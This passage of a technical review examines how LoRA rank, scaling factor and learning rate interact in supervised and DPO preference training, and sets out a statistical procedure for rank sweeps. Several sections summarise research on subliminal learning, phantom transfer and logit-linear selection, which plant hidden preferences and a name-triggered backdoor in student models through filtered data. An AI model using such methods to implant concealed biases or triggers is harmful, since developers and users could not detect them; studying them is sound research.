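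LoRA can fall short of full fine-tuning for reasons other than low rank. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size increased, and that raising the rank did not help. They attribute this to the way a product of two matrices trains. They did not test for this effect in preference training, where batches can also be large. Cundy and Gleave, for example, used 256 examples per batch for DPO and 512 for GRPO.

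### Full fine-tuning on GPT-2

A small DPO study found a clear advantage for full fine-tuning. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. After three epochs of SFT on 283,000 pairs of questions, accuracy on held-out pairs was:

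| r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.67% | 86.34% | 85.15% | 89.24% |

Feng and Yang then trained the SFT models further and applied DPO. Full fine-tuning rose from 89.87 per cent with SFT to 90.05 with DPO, and the rank-8 adapter rose from 87.70 to 88.48, so full fine-tuning's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 1.6. The remaining gap is probably left over from SFT, because each DPO run started from its own SFT model. Feng and Yang ran each setting only once and did not compare ranks under DPO.

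The task also hardly counts as preference training, which normally involves judging between whole responses. Here the preferred response was the correct label and the rejected response was the wrong one. With only two labels, the SFT loss is −log σ(d), where d is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Feng and Yang write their DPO loss without a reference model, as −log σ(βd), with β = 0.2. The two losses differ only in the factor β, so their version of DPO is almost the same classification training as their SFT.

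The results also don't show that a higher rank would close the gap, since rank 16 did worse than rank 4. Feng and Yang suggest that three epochs were too few to make use of the extra parameters. The learning rate may also have been too low. They used 0.0002 for every LoRA rank, which is four times their rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb is ten times the full fine-tuning rate.

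A lack of storage probably wasn't the cause. The 283,000 labels contain at most 283,000 bits. At rank 8, adapting just one 768 by 768 matrix in each of GPT-2's 12 layers would train 147,456 numbers, which could hold about 295,000 bits. The adapter may still have had too few independent directions, but testing that would require ranks well above 16, each with its own learning rate.

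## Sweeps with the learning rate retuned at each rank

Research on hidden biases in training data most clearly demonstrates the third view, that many apparent effects of rank come from step size. In that research, retuning the learning rate changed which rank performed best.

### An inverted U that disappeared

In subliminal learning, one language model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue short lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any completion that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model but isn't given the prompt. It often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

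In *Subliminal Learning Is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief and colleagues compared LoRA ranks at one shared learning rate and found that the preference transferred best at middle ranks and poorly at low and high ranks. Feng, Springer and colleagues reproduced this pattern in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), using Qwen2.5 7B and 10,000 number sequences. When they tuned the learning rate separately at each rank, with three seeds, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly, and transfer fell steadily as rank rose.

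On a set of 25,800 sequences, with tuned learning rates, a rank-1 student named cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. Transfer of a preference for owls, dogs or dolphins also fell between rank 1 and rank 256.

The shared learning rate was misleading because of the scaling rule. Feng and colleagues set α equal to the rank, so the first step under Adam grew in proportion to rank. At a learning rate that suited the middle ranks, the lowest-rank adapters changed too little to learn the preference.

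The right side of the U remained after the learning rate was retuned at each rank, so it is a real effect of rank. A lack of capacity cannot explain it. After training on 10,000 sequences, the rank-8 student named cat 62 per cent of the time and the rank-128 student never did. When the researchers added a penalty that pulled the adapter's weights towards zero, the rank-128 student reached 78 per cent. Its weight change then lay almost entirely in one direction per matrix, although 128 were available.

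Feng and colleagues explain this as regularization, meaning any constraint that favours simpler solutions. A large adapter can fit a small dataset by memorizing individual sequences, but a small or penalized adapter does better by learning what the sequences have in common, which is the influence of the teacher's prompt. If they are right, more data should also help, because each new sequence makes memorizing harder. With 500,000 sequences, every rank did acquire the preference strongly, and the curve was nearly flat. Making 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences did not have the same effect.

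The table gives the percentage of answers that named the owl or Catholicism, from single runs. The second row comes from phantom transfer, a related method in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes every answer that mentions the teacher's preference. The student for that row was Gemma 3 4B.

| Preference and data | r = 2 | r = 8 | r = 128 | r = 256 | Full fine-tuning |
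|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls, 250,000 number sequences | 98 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 86 (1 million sequences) |
| Catholicism, filtered answers | 53 | 54 | 38 | 26 | 14 |

The owl results also contradict the claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, since full fine-tuning transferred the preference once it had enough data.

The students in this experiment learned to continue lists of numbers through SFT, not preference training, and the outcome was a side effect that a developer would want to avoid. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that rank 1 gives the best win rates, but it does show that using the same learning rate at every rank can produce a smooth, plausible curve that peaks at the wrong rank. It also counts against treating low rank as a safety measure, because the lowest-rank adapters picked up hidden biases most readily.

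### Tuned for what?

The result of a retuned sweep can depend on the metric used for tuning. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which the student expressed the preference most often, excluding rates that made its writing incoherent. As a check, they also chose rates by the loss on held-out number sequences, as someone unaware of the hidden preference would. For cats and dolphins, transfer still fell as rank increased. For owls and dogs, the rates with the lowest loss were too low for the preference to transfer, so transfer was low at every rank and the effect of rank disappeared. In phantom transfer, both methods gave much the same curve.

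The same problem could arise in preference training. The learning rate that minimizes the DPO loss on held-out pairs may not give the highest win rate, and the mismatch could be larger at some ranks than at others. A sweep that chose learning rates by loss but compared ranks by judged win rate would then still mix the effects of rank and learning rate.

### Measured optimal rates

Thinking Machines Lab has measured most systematically how the best learning rate depends on rank. In its supervised runs on Tulu 3, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, and was lower at rank 1. The company also fitted a formula to the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning on 14 Llama and Qwen models. In that formula, LoRA's best rate is 9.8 times the full fine-tuning rate. For runs of under about 100 steps, the researchers suggest a multiplier of around 15, though they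 describe the evidence as anecdotal.

A small independent replication, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, trained Qwen3 4B and also found a ratio of about ten. In its supervised runs, the best learning rate was lower at lower ranks.

The scaling factor γ explains why this result differs from the subliminal-learning study, where the lowest ranks needed much higher learning rates than the others. Thinking Machines Lab fixed α at 32 and divided by the rank, so γ fell from 32 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 32 and 0.125 at rank 256. In the subliminal-learning study, Feng and colleagues kept γ at 1 for all three ranks. The two setups therefore use the same scaling at rank 32. Below that rank, the subliminal-learning adapters have the smaller γ and need a higher learning rate to compensate, and above it they need a lower one.

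With constant γ, the best learning rate is higher at lower ranks, and the size of the difference depends on the length of the run. By the inverse-square-root rule, the best rate at rank 1 should be about 5.7 times the best rate at rank 32. If only the first steps mattered, it would be 32 times as high. With α fixed at 32, the best rate should be the same at both ranks in either case. A developer who uses α = r but copies a rank-1 learning rate from the Thinking Machines experiments would therefore train far too slowly, and might conclude that rank 1 lacks capacity.

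### Changing α and leaving the rank alone

The effect of step size on win rates is easiest to see when the rank is fixed. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained LLaMA 7B with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and a reward model based on human preferences. The adapters had rank 8 and covered only the attention matrices. A pool of language models judged the responses to AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

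With α = 64, the policy's win rate was 47.5 per cent, compared with 37.0 per cent for the SFT model it started from. With α = 1, the default in the original LoRA code, the win rate was about 6 points lower, which removed more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning. For comparison, the largest difference in win rate between ranks 1 and 16 among Google's PaLM 2 S policies was 3.4 points, on helpfulness.

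Lowering α from 64 to 1 makes γ, and therefore the first step, 64 times smaller. Sweeping the rank from 4 to 256 with α = r changes the first step by the same factor, so an effect of step size in that sweep could look like an effect of rank.

Sun and colleagues mention the result in passing and don't report retuning the learning rate for α = 1. A higher learning rate would probably have recovered some of the loss. More steps might have helped too, since the win rate with α = 64 kept rising until about step 100, when they took their measurements. The 6-point loss therefore measures the effect of pairing α = 1 with a poorly matched learning rate, and doesn't show whether a small α is harmful in itself.

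*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* compares raising α with raising the learning rate in a supervised experiment. The researchers trained Llama 3 1B for one epoch on 100,000 examples from Tulu 3. Starting from α = 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002, they increased one setting at a time, using the same multiples for each. Raising either setting lowered the loss at first, then increased it once the multiple became too large. Raising α reached a lower minimum loss, at a much higher multiple. High ranks gained most from a larger α, so a sweep that fixes α at a small value can underrate them even if it retunes the learning rate at each rank.

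In the same study, the researchers confirmed the tenfold rule at α = 16, where LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The best rate fell as α rose, and with α at 256 or more, LoRA worked well at the full fine-tuning rate. They conclude that LoRA needs high learning rates only because people set α too low. If so, the tenfold ratio applies only to the usual values of α and can't be carried over to an adapter with α = 512.

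Thinking Machines Lab had tried to derive the ratio from theory and got the model's width divided by 2α. For a width of 4096 and α = 32, this gives 64, which is far from the measured value, but the formula correctly predicts that the ratio falls as α rises.

### Google's reward models and policies

Sidahmed and colleagues retuned the reward models for two of their tasks at each LoRA rank, trying four learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0002. They also varied dropout, which randomly switches off a share of a network's activations during training to reduce overfitting. These are the best retuned results for preference data. The table gives the best settings for PaLM 2 S.

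| Task and setting | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Helpfulness, dropout | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| UI automation, learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| UI automation, dropout | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The best learning rates for ranks 1, 4 and 8 are within a factor of two of each other, in no consistent order. With 24 combinations of settings for helpfulness and 16 for UI automation, differences of this size may just reflect which combination happened to score slightly higher. Rank 16's best rate is a fifth of rank 8's on helpfulness and a quarter of it on UI automation. The inverse-square-root rule predicts a drop of only about 30 per cent when rank doubles, so it does not explain drops this large.

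Four of the eight LoRA rates are also at the edge of the range. On helpfulness, the best rate was the lowest one tried for rank 16 and the highest for rank 4. On UI automation, the best rate was the highest one tried for both rank 1 and rank 8. A wider search might have improved any of these reward models, including the rank-1 model for UI automation, which had the lowest accuracy of the four.

For the other two text tasks, Sidahmed and colleagues report a single best LoRA learning rate, 0.0002 for harmlessness and 0.0001 for Reddit summaries, which they appear to have used at every rank. This may explain why rank 16 was about 4 points less accurate than rank 8 on harmlessness. On the two tasks where the learning rate was tuned separately at each rank, rank 16 needed a much lower rate, and ranks 8 and 16 were within 0.3 points of each other. If rank 16 also needed a much lower rate for harmlessness,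 0.0002 would have been too high for it.

The tenfold rule holds for some of these reward models but not all. LoRA's best learning rate was ten times the full fine-tuning rate on Reddit summaries and twenty times on harmlessness. On helpfulness, full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 1 and 8 all did best at 0.0001.

The policies had less tuning. Sidahmed and colleagues list a single learning rate for each of the two kinds of summary. For the Gemini Pro policies that answered questions about images, they list a rate of 0.00000001, chosen after trying only one other value, ten times as high. They give no separate rate for full fine-tuning. If both methods used the same rate, LoRA was probably at a disadvantage, which could account for part of its shortfall on this task.

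The helpfulness reward model, trained with a learning rate chosen for each rank, was most accurate at rank 4, while the policies, which seem to have used the same learning rates across ranks, did best at rank 16 on four of five tasks. If γ stayed constant, larger steps at higher rank would produce the policy result. But the paper doesn't specify α, so a real benefit from the added capacity is just as possible.

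### A peak at rank 16 in a preference embedding

A smaller experiment shows how tuning at one rank can make a sweep peak at that rank. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which turns statements into lists of numbers and places similar statements close together. They wanted closeness to reflect agreement, whereas ordinary embeddings put "it should be legal" very near "it should be illegal" because the wording is almost the same.

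Each training example has an anchor statement, a match that expresses the same opinion in different words, and a distractor that reverses the opinion in similar words. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with a statement's cosine similarity to the anchor as its score. The share of held-out examples in which the model scored the match above the distractor rose from 48.3 to 80.0 per cent after training.

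The researchers used validation data to choose rank 16, a learning rate of 0.000125 and 750 examples. They then varied the rank from 4 to 64, keeping α at three times the rank and everything else fixed. Since γ was 3 throughout, the first step was a quarter as large at rank 4 as at rank 16, and four times as large at rank 64.

Training lasted only 46 steps. At this learning rate, the A matrix would need well over 100 steps to move away from its random start, so the difference in step size between ranks should have persisted to the end. Blair and colleagues also stopped early because longer training would teach the model to treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement. An intermediate amount of movement is therefore best. Low ranks would move too little and high ranks too much, which would make rank 16 look best even if every rank had enough capacity. Rerunning the sweep with about four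 times the learning rate at rank 4 and a quarter of it at rank 64 would test this.

The same paper contains another estimate of how many directions preferences need. Blair and colleagues froze the embedding model and used people's votes on a single topic to learn a linear map from its output to a smaller space. Accuracy rose with the number of dimensions up to about 20, then levelled off. The number of dimensions limits how opinions are read out of an embedding, while a LoRA rank limits the change to each of many weight matrices, so the figure of 20 doesn't translate into a LoRA rank. The result does suggest that preferences on one political topic involve more than one or two independent features.

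### Which rank effects survive

Some effects of rank remain after the learning rate is retuned at each rank. The best established is the capacity limit that Thinking Machines Lab found at low ranks on large supervised datasets. The lab found no such limit in its reinforcement learning runs on mathematics.

For preference training, the evidence from sweeps that retuned the learning rate at each rank comes from Google's two reward models, where rank 1 was slightly less accurate than the best rank. The sweeps covered a narrow range of learning rates, so even this small difference is hard to attribute to rank.

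The subliminal-learning experiments include a more convincing case of rank 1 being too small. Feng and colleagues gave a teacher based on Qwen3.5 9B a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The teacher answered in French if a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then trained students to match the teacher's token probabilities on number sequences, tuning the learning rate at each rank. The backdoor transferred less at ranks 1 and 2 than at ranks 3 to 8, and less again from rank 32 upwards. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer it at any learning rate.

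The researchers then cut the teacher's adapter down to its strongest directions. Keeping one direction per matrix preserved nearly all of the French answers, but preserving the full difference in probability between French and English took about three. For a love of cats or owls, one or two directions accounted for most of the effect. This fits the idea that a behaviour has a minimum rank, below which the adapter can't represent it and above which extra rank gives no benefit or even does harm. However, because they tested only one teacher, the best rank for students could also depend on the rank of the teacher's adapter, which was 8.

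The result was different when the teacher had learned a skill, counting letters. Students at ranks from 1 to 128 acquired about the same amount of the skill, and fully fine-tuned students acquired about half as much. Behaviours more complex than a favourite animal therefore do not always need a rank above 1 to transfer.

Feng and colleagues ran a more direct test in a toy experiment with handwritten digits. They restricted the teacher's weight change to a chosen rank and trained students at many ranks, tuning the learning rate for each. The students' accuracy stopped improving once their rank was close to the teacher's. In preference training, nobody knows the equivalent rank in advance, because people's preferences don't come from a teacher with a known rank.

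### Retuned DPO

The closest thing to a fully retuned DPO sweep is also in the subliminal-learning paper. It uses logit-linear selection, which plants a hidden preference by choosing examples from an existing preference dataset. For each pair, a model computes

w = [log π(y⁺|x, s) − log π(y⁻|x, s)] − [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)]

where s is a system prompt such as "You really love owls." The score w is high if the prompt makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers keep only high-scoring pairs, few of which have anything to do with owls, and train a student on them with DPO.

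Feng and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on pairs from four public datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and the Reddit comments that Google used. They tested every power-of-two rank from 1 to 1024, as well as full fine-tuning. At each rank they tried learning rates a factor of two apart and extended the range if the best rate was at the edge, although three of the chosen rates were still at the edge of their range. They measured the share of the model's short stories that featured an owl, which was 0.5 per cent before training.

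Where the preference transferred, it did so more strongly at low ranks than with full fine-tuning. The trend across LoRA ranks was milder than with number sequences, with transfer falling as rank rose on some datasets and staying roughly flat on others. Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased both the number of owls and the accuracy with which the student ordered held-out pairs. At β = 0.64, that accuracy rose further but owls became less common. Two outcomes of the same DPO runs can thus favour different values of β, and they could also favour different ranks.

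The experiment shows that retuning the learning rate at each of eleven ranks in a DPO sweep takes modest compute, at least for a model with 1 billion parameters. It can't supply the missing win rates, because the researchers selected the pairs for their hidden bias and cut the responses from the public datasets to their first 20 tokens. A judge's verdict on these students would therefore reveal little about ordinary preference training.

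None of the DPO comparisons by Hugging Face, Hounie and colleagues, Oi and colleagues, and Plaut reports choosing a separate learning rate for each rank. Someone may have run a sweep that did this and measured win rates, but the best-known claims about rank in DPO, both those favoring single-digit ranks and those favoring ranks in the hundreds, are not based on one.

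## How to run a sweep and choose a rank

Many differences between ranks in published sweeps are no larger than the measurement error. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between the win rates of two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

The number of prompts needed for each model is roughly

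n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the win rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the two ranks are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a true difference of δ. For a win rate near 50 per cent and a difference of 2 points, n is about 9,800, or twelve times the size of AlpacaEval. Rates near 100 per cent vary less, so it takes only about 1,100 prompts to detect a rise in the harmless rate from 96 to 98 per cent.

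The experimenter can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their verdicts prompt by prompt. Only prompts on which one model wins and the other loses then add to the error. If D is the share of such prompts, the standard error of the difference is about √(D/n). D is 50 per cent when the verdicts are unrelated and each model wins half the time. Two adapters trained on the same data should agree more often, which lowers D and the standard error.

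| Prompts with different verdicts (D) | Standard error on 805 prompts | Difference detectable with 805 prompts | Prompts needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 7.0 points | 9,800 |
| 30% | 1.9 points | 5.4 points | 5,900 |
| 20% | 1.6 points | 4.4 points | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 3.1 points | 2,000 |

MT-Bench has the same problem. Oi and colleagues report a standard error of 0.08 for their DPO model's MT-Bench score. The difference between two scores with that standard error has a standard error of about 0.11, which is nearly as large as rank-stabilized scaling's lead in the OpenChat experiment.

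### Why more prompts are not enough

Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different models, because the seed determines the initial values of A and the order of the training data. Evaluating on more prompts measures each model more precisely, but it doesn't show how another seed would have turned out. If scores have a standard deviation of s across seeds and each rank has k runs, the standard error of the difference between two ranks' mean scores is at least s√(2/k). With s = 1 point, detecting a 2-point difference takes about four runs per rank, even with unlimited prompts.

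The standard deviation across seeds varies widely between experiments. For DPO, Oi and colleagues measured 0.19 points with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and 0.61 points with Qwen3 8B on 500 harder problems. Kazakov and Javat found 7.6 points for full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference would take more than 200 runs per rank.

A result can have a small seed standard deviation and still be imprecise, because every run answers the same test problems. The 0.19-point standard deviation on GSM8K comes from three runs on the same 1,319 problems. Using a different set of similar problems would change the accuracy by about 1.3 points (one standard error).

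Three runs also give a poor estimate of s. The true value could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. If s is about the same at every rank, the experimenter can pool the estimates from all the ranks. With three runs at each of four ranks, the plausible range narrows to 0.7 to 1.9 times the pooled estimate.

### Judge error and response length

Sidahmed and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 50 examples. It agreed with 77.2 per cent of the labels for summaries and 90.7 per cent of those for harmlessness. With so few examples, these figures have standard errors of about 6 and 4 points.

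If a judge reverses the correct verdict at random on a share e of prompts, the measured difference between two ranks shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. If we count every disagreement with human labels on summaries as a reversal, e is 22.8 per cent, and a true difference of 2 points would appear as 1.1. Detecting it would take about 33,000 prompts per model instead of 9,800. For harmlessness, the number of prompts would rise by half. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because human labels also contain mistakes and some of the disagreements on summaries may have been between a win and a tie.

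Using more prompts can reduce random error, but it won't correct a judge's consistent preference for longer responses. In one of the conversation experiments by Oi and colleagues, a change to the DPO loss raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 37.9 to 40.2 per cent, but the length-controlled win rate rose only from 40.3 to 41.0 per cent. Rank could have a similar effect if larger adapters move the policy further and make its responses longer. A sweep should therefore report the average response length at each rank and use a length-controlled win rate. Length control can also reduce random error. For the standard DPO model in this experiment, the standard error was 1.46 points for the raw win rate and 0.81 points for the length-controlled win rate.

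### The procedure

1. Fix the starting model, data, β, batch size, number of epochs, adapted matrices and scaling rule. Standard scaling with a fixed α keeps the best learning rates for different ranks close together, so a smaller grid is enough.
2. Choose widely spaced ranks, such as 1, 8, 64 and 256. Add full fine-tuning if there is enough memory, to show what training can achieve without a rank limit.
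3. At each rank, try at least four learning rates, each twice the one before. Score the models on a set of tuning prompts with the same metric that will decide the final comparison.
4. If the best rate at some rank is the lowest or highest tried, add rates beyond it until the best one has a worse rate on either side.
5. Retrain each rank at its best rate with at least three new seeds, and score these models on new prompts.
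6. Choose the smallest rank that is within error of the best, provided that the error is small enough to rule out a loss that would matter.

The final comparison needs new seeds and prompts because the highest score in a grid is usually partly luck. If five learning rates are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 1.8 points, the best score will be about 2 points too high on average. Extending the grid at one rank gives that rank more chances of a high score by luck.

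The condition in the last step matters because a large error makes small ranks look adequate: if the sweep is noisy enough, even rank 1 will nearly always be within error of the best rank. Before the sweep, the developer should decide how large a loss is acceptable, say 2 points of win rate, and afterwards reject any rank whose loss could plausibly be larger.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer runs DPO with standard scaling and α = 32, and starts with four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.00004. The table gives percentage win rates against the SFT model on the tuning prompts.

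| Rank | 0.0000025 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 51.0 |
| 8 | not run | 58.8 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 56.3 |
| 64 | not run | 59.1 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| 256 | not run | 58.9 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 56.1 |

At rank 1, the lowest of the original rates does best, so the developer also tries 0.0000025. It does worse, which confirms 0.000005 as the best rate. If the developer had used 0.000005 for every rank, all four ranks would have scored within half a point of each other, and rank 1 would have looked sufficient.

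The developer then trains three new models at each rank's best rate and tests them on 4,000 new prompts.

| Rank | Learning rate | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 8 | 0.00001 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| 64 | 0.00002 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| 256 | 0.00001 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 61.0 |

The pooled seed standard deviation is 0.51 points, so the difference between two ranks has a standard error of 0.51 × √(2/3), or 0.42 points. To find the error due to the choice of prompts, the developer averages each rank's three verdicts on each prompt and subtracts one rank's average from the other's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, their standard error is 0.3/√4,000, which is 0.0047, or 0.47 points. The combined standard error is √(0.42² + 0.47²), or about 0.63 points, so the 95 per cent margin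 is about 1.2 points. This is slightly too large, because the two standard errors include some of the same randomness.

Rank 8 is 0.4 points behind rank 256, and its true deficit is unlikely to exceed 1.6 points, which is less than the 2 points the developer will tolerate. Rank 1 is 3.5 points behind, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 4.7. The developer therefore chooses rank 8.

With one seed per rank and 805 prompts, the standard error would have been about 1.7 points if a fifth of the verdicts differed between ranks. The sweep would then have had only about a 50% chance of detecting rank 1's deficit.

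### β and equal divergence

The best β for DPO depends on the model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the TRL library's reference page for DPO, gives a default of 0.1. Oi and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on GSM8K and found that 0.5 worked best for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, and 1 for Llama 3 8B and DeepSeekMath 7B. A sweep at a single β may therefore favour ranks that happen to move the model by a suitable amount at that value.

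The effect of β also depends on the formula it appears in. In their summarization experiments, Sidahmed and colleagues used β = 0.05 and maximized (1 − β) times the reward minus β times the KL divergence. The usual objective does not multiply the reward by 1 − β, which makes little difference at such a low β. At β = 0.5, their formula would make the KL penalty twice as strong relative to the reward as the usual one does.

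Runs with the same β but different ranks can end up at different distances from the reference model. A DPO run stops after a set number of steps, and how far the policy has moved by then also depends on the rank, α and learning rate. The experimenter should therefore record each run's KL divergence from the reference model as well as β.

TRL's DPO logs do not include this KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the policy writes itself. They contain β·log(π/π_ref) for the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset. The gap between these logged values is a poor substitute because, as Hugging Face notes, DPO usually widens it by making rejected responses less likely, and we can infer little from that about what the policy now writes instead.

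Measuring the KL divergence takes little extra work with LoRA. The trained model writes responses to a few hundred new prompts, and the experimenter computes each response's log-probability with the adapter on and then off. If the frozen model was the DPO reference, the average difference is the KL divergence. The divergence is worth reporting both per response and per token, because longer responses accumulate more of it.

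With these measurements, the experimenter can compare ranks at equal KL divergence. For each rank, they save models from several points in training or from several learning rates, and plot win rate against divergence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rank 8 reaches a 58 per cent win rate at a divergence of 8, while rank 64 reaches 61 per cent at 18. If rank 8 also reaches 61 per cent when a higher learning rate takes it to a divergence of 18, the original gap came from the difference in divergence. If it reaches only 59 per cent there, the extra directions at rank 64 help the policy improve more at the same divergence.

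The highest win rate on each curve matters more for choosing a rank than the win rate at any one divergence. A rank-1 adapter could match larger ones at small divergences but be unable to reach the divergence where they do best. Two policies with the same average divergence can also differ, since one may change slightly on every prompt and the other greatly on a few.

### What a higher rank costs

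In the OpenChat experiment, Hugging Face used eight 40 GB A100 GPUs, so the roughly 12 extra minutes at rank 256 added less than two GPU-hours.

Full fine-tuning takes more time and memory than LoRA, but the difference is smaller in reinforcement learning than in reward-model training. Sidahmed and colleagues found that LoRA reward models trained 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast as fully fine-tuned ones and used 43 to 74 per cent of the peak memory. LoRA policies trained 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast and used 74 to 80 per cent of the memory. The policy timings also included generating and scoring responses, which LoRA does not speed up much.

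Training at a high rank can take too much memory for a single GPU. With adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA trains about 21 million parameters at rank 8 and 670 million at rank 256. Training with Adam in 32-bit precision takes 16 bytes per parameter, to store its value, its gradient and two running averages. This comes to about 0.3 gigabytes at rank 8 and 11 gigabytes at rank 256. The frozen model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits, reduces this to about 4 gigabytes, which is less than the rank-256 adapter needs.

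The compute a sweep needs depends much more on the number of runs than on the ranks. If each of the 29 runs in the worked example took a little over two hours on eight GPUs, as in the OpenChat experiment, the sweep would take about 63 hours, or about 500 GPU-hours. RapidFire AI, which works with TRL, trains several DPO configurations at once and lets the user stop the weaker ones early. Stopping runs early saves compute but may favour learning rates that are too high for a full run, because the best rate tends to be higher in short runs.

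### What the libraries recommend

PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, defaults to rank 8 and α = 8, according to its documentation. TRL builds on PEFT but has its own command-line defaults. Tinker is a model-training service from Thinking Machines.

| Setting | Rank | α | Matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFT default | 8 | 8 | Query and value |
| TRL command-line default | 16 | 32 | As in PEFT |
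| TRL guide, reinforcement learning | 1 to 32 | 32 in its rank-1 example | All |
| TRL guide, large SFT datasets | 256 | 16 in its example | All |
| Tinker default | 32 | not stated | All recommended |

None of this documentation recommends a rank specifically for DPO. For supervised training, Thinking Machines suggests a rank that gives the adapter at least as many parameters as the training responses have tokens. The OpenChat dataset had at most about 123 million tokens, so this rule would require a rank of about 50 at most if the adapter covered every attention and MLP matrix. Whether the rule applies to DPO is unknown.

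The advice on which matrices to adapt conflicts with some libraries' defaults. The Tinker documentation and TRL's guide to the findings of Thinking Machines Lab recommend adapting every weight matrix. But PEFT's implementation of the method by Hu and colleagues adapts only the query and value matrices unless the user sets the option "all-linear". NVIDIA's *LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation)* says that one version of the NeMo RL library adapts all linear layers when the list of matrices is left empty. On Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices has about six times as many parameters as one of the same rank on the query and value matrices. Someone who switches libraries without specifying the matrices may therefore be comparing adapters of very different sizes.

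The advice on α is also inconsistent. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, from an older version of the TRL documentation, says α is typically twice the rank, but several of its examples use rank 32 with α = 16. The newer TRL guide says the best learning rate is roughly independent of rank. This holds when α is fixed, but not when α is twice the rank, because γ is then constant. By the inverse-square-root rule, a developer who follows both and raises the rank from 8 to 256 will have a learning rate about 5.7 times too high.

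Recommended learning rates differ even more widely. For DPO with LoRA, Hugging Face suggests 0.000005 on its older TRL page and about 0.00001 on the newer one. The newer page's adapter example sets no learning rate, so it trains at the default of 0.000001. An example from Liquid AI trains a rank-16 DPO adapter at 0.0000005, the rate recommended on the older TRL page for full fine-tuning.

The Tinker documentation recommends multiplying the full fine-tuning learning rate by 20 to 100 when switching to LoRA, instead of the usual 10. It gives factors of 32 for Llama 3.2 1B and 128 for Llama 3.1 70B. Both equal the model's width divided by 64, as the theoretical formula from Tinker's developer predicts for α = 32. The documentation appears to use this formula even though the developer's own measurements contradicted it. The tenfold rule is a better starting point, and a learning-rate grid will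 correct it if necessary.

A developer who can do only a few DPO runs should use them to compare learning rates. Rank 16 or 32 on every attention and MLP matrix is a reasonable choice, because it takes little more compute than rank 1 and provides extra capacity for tasks that need it. With α = 32, the first learning rates to try are 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00002.
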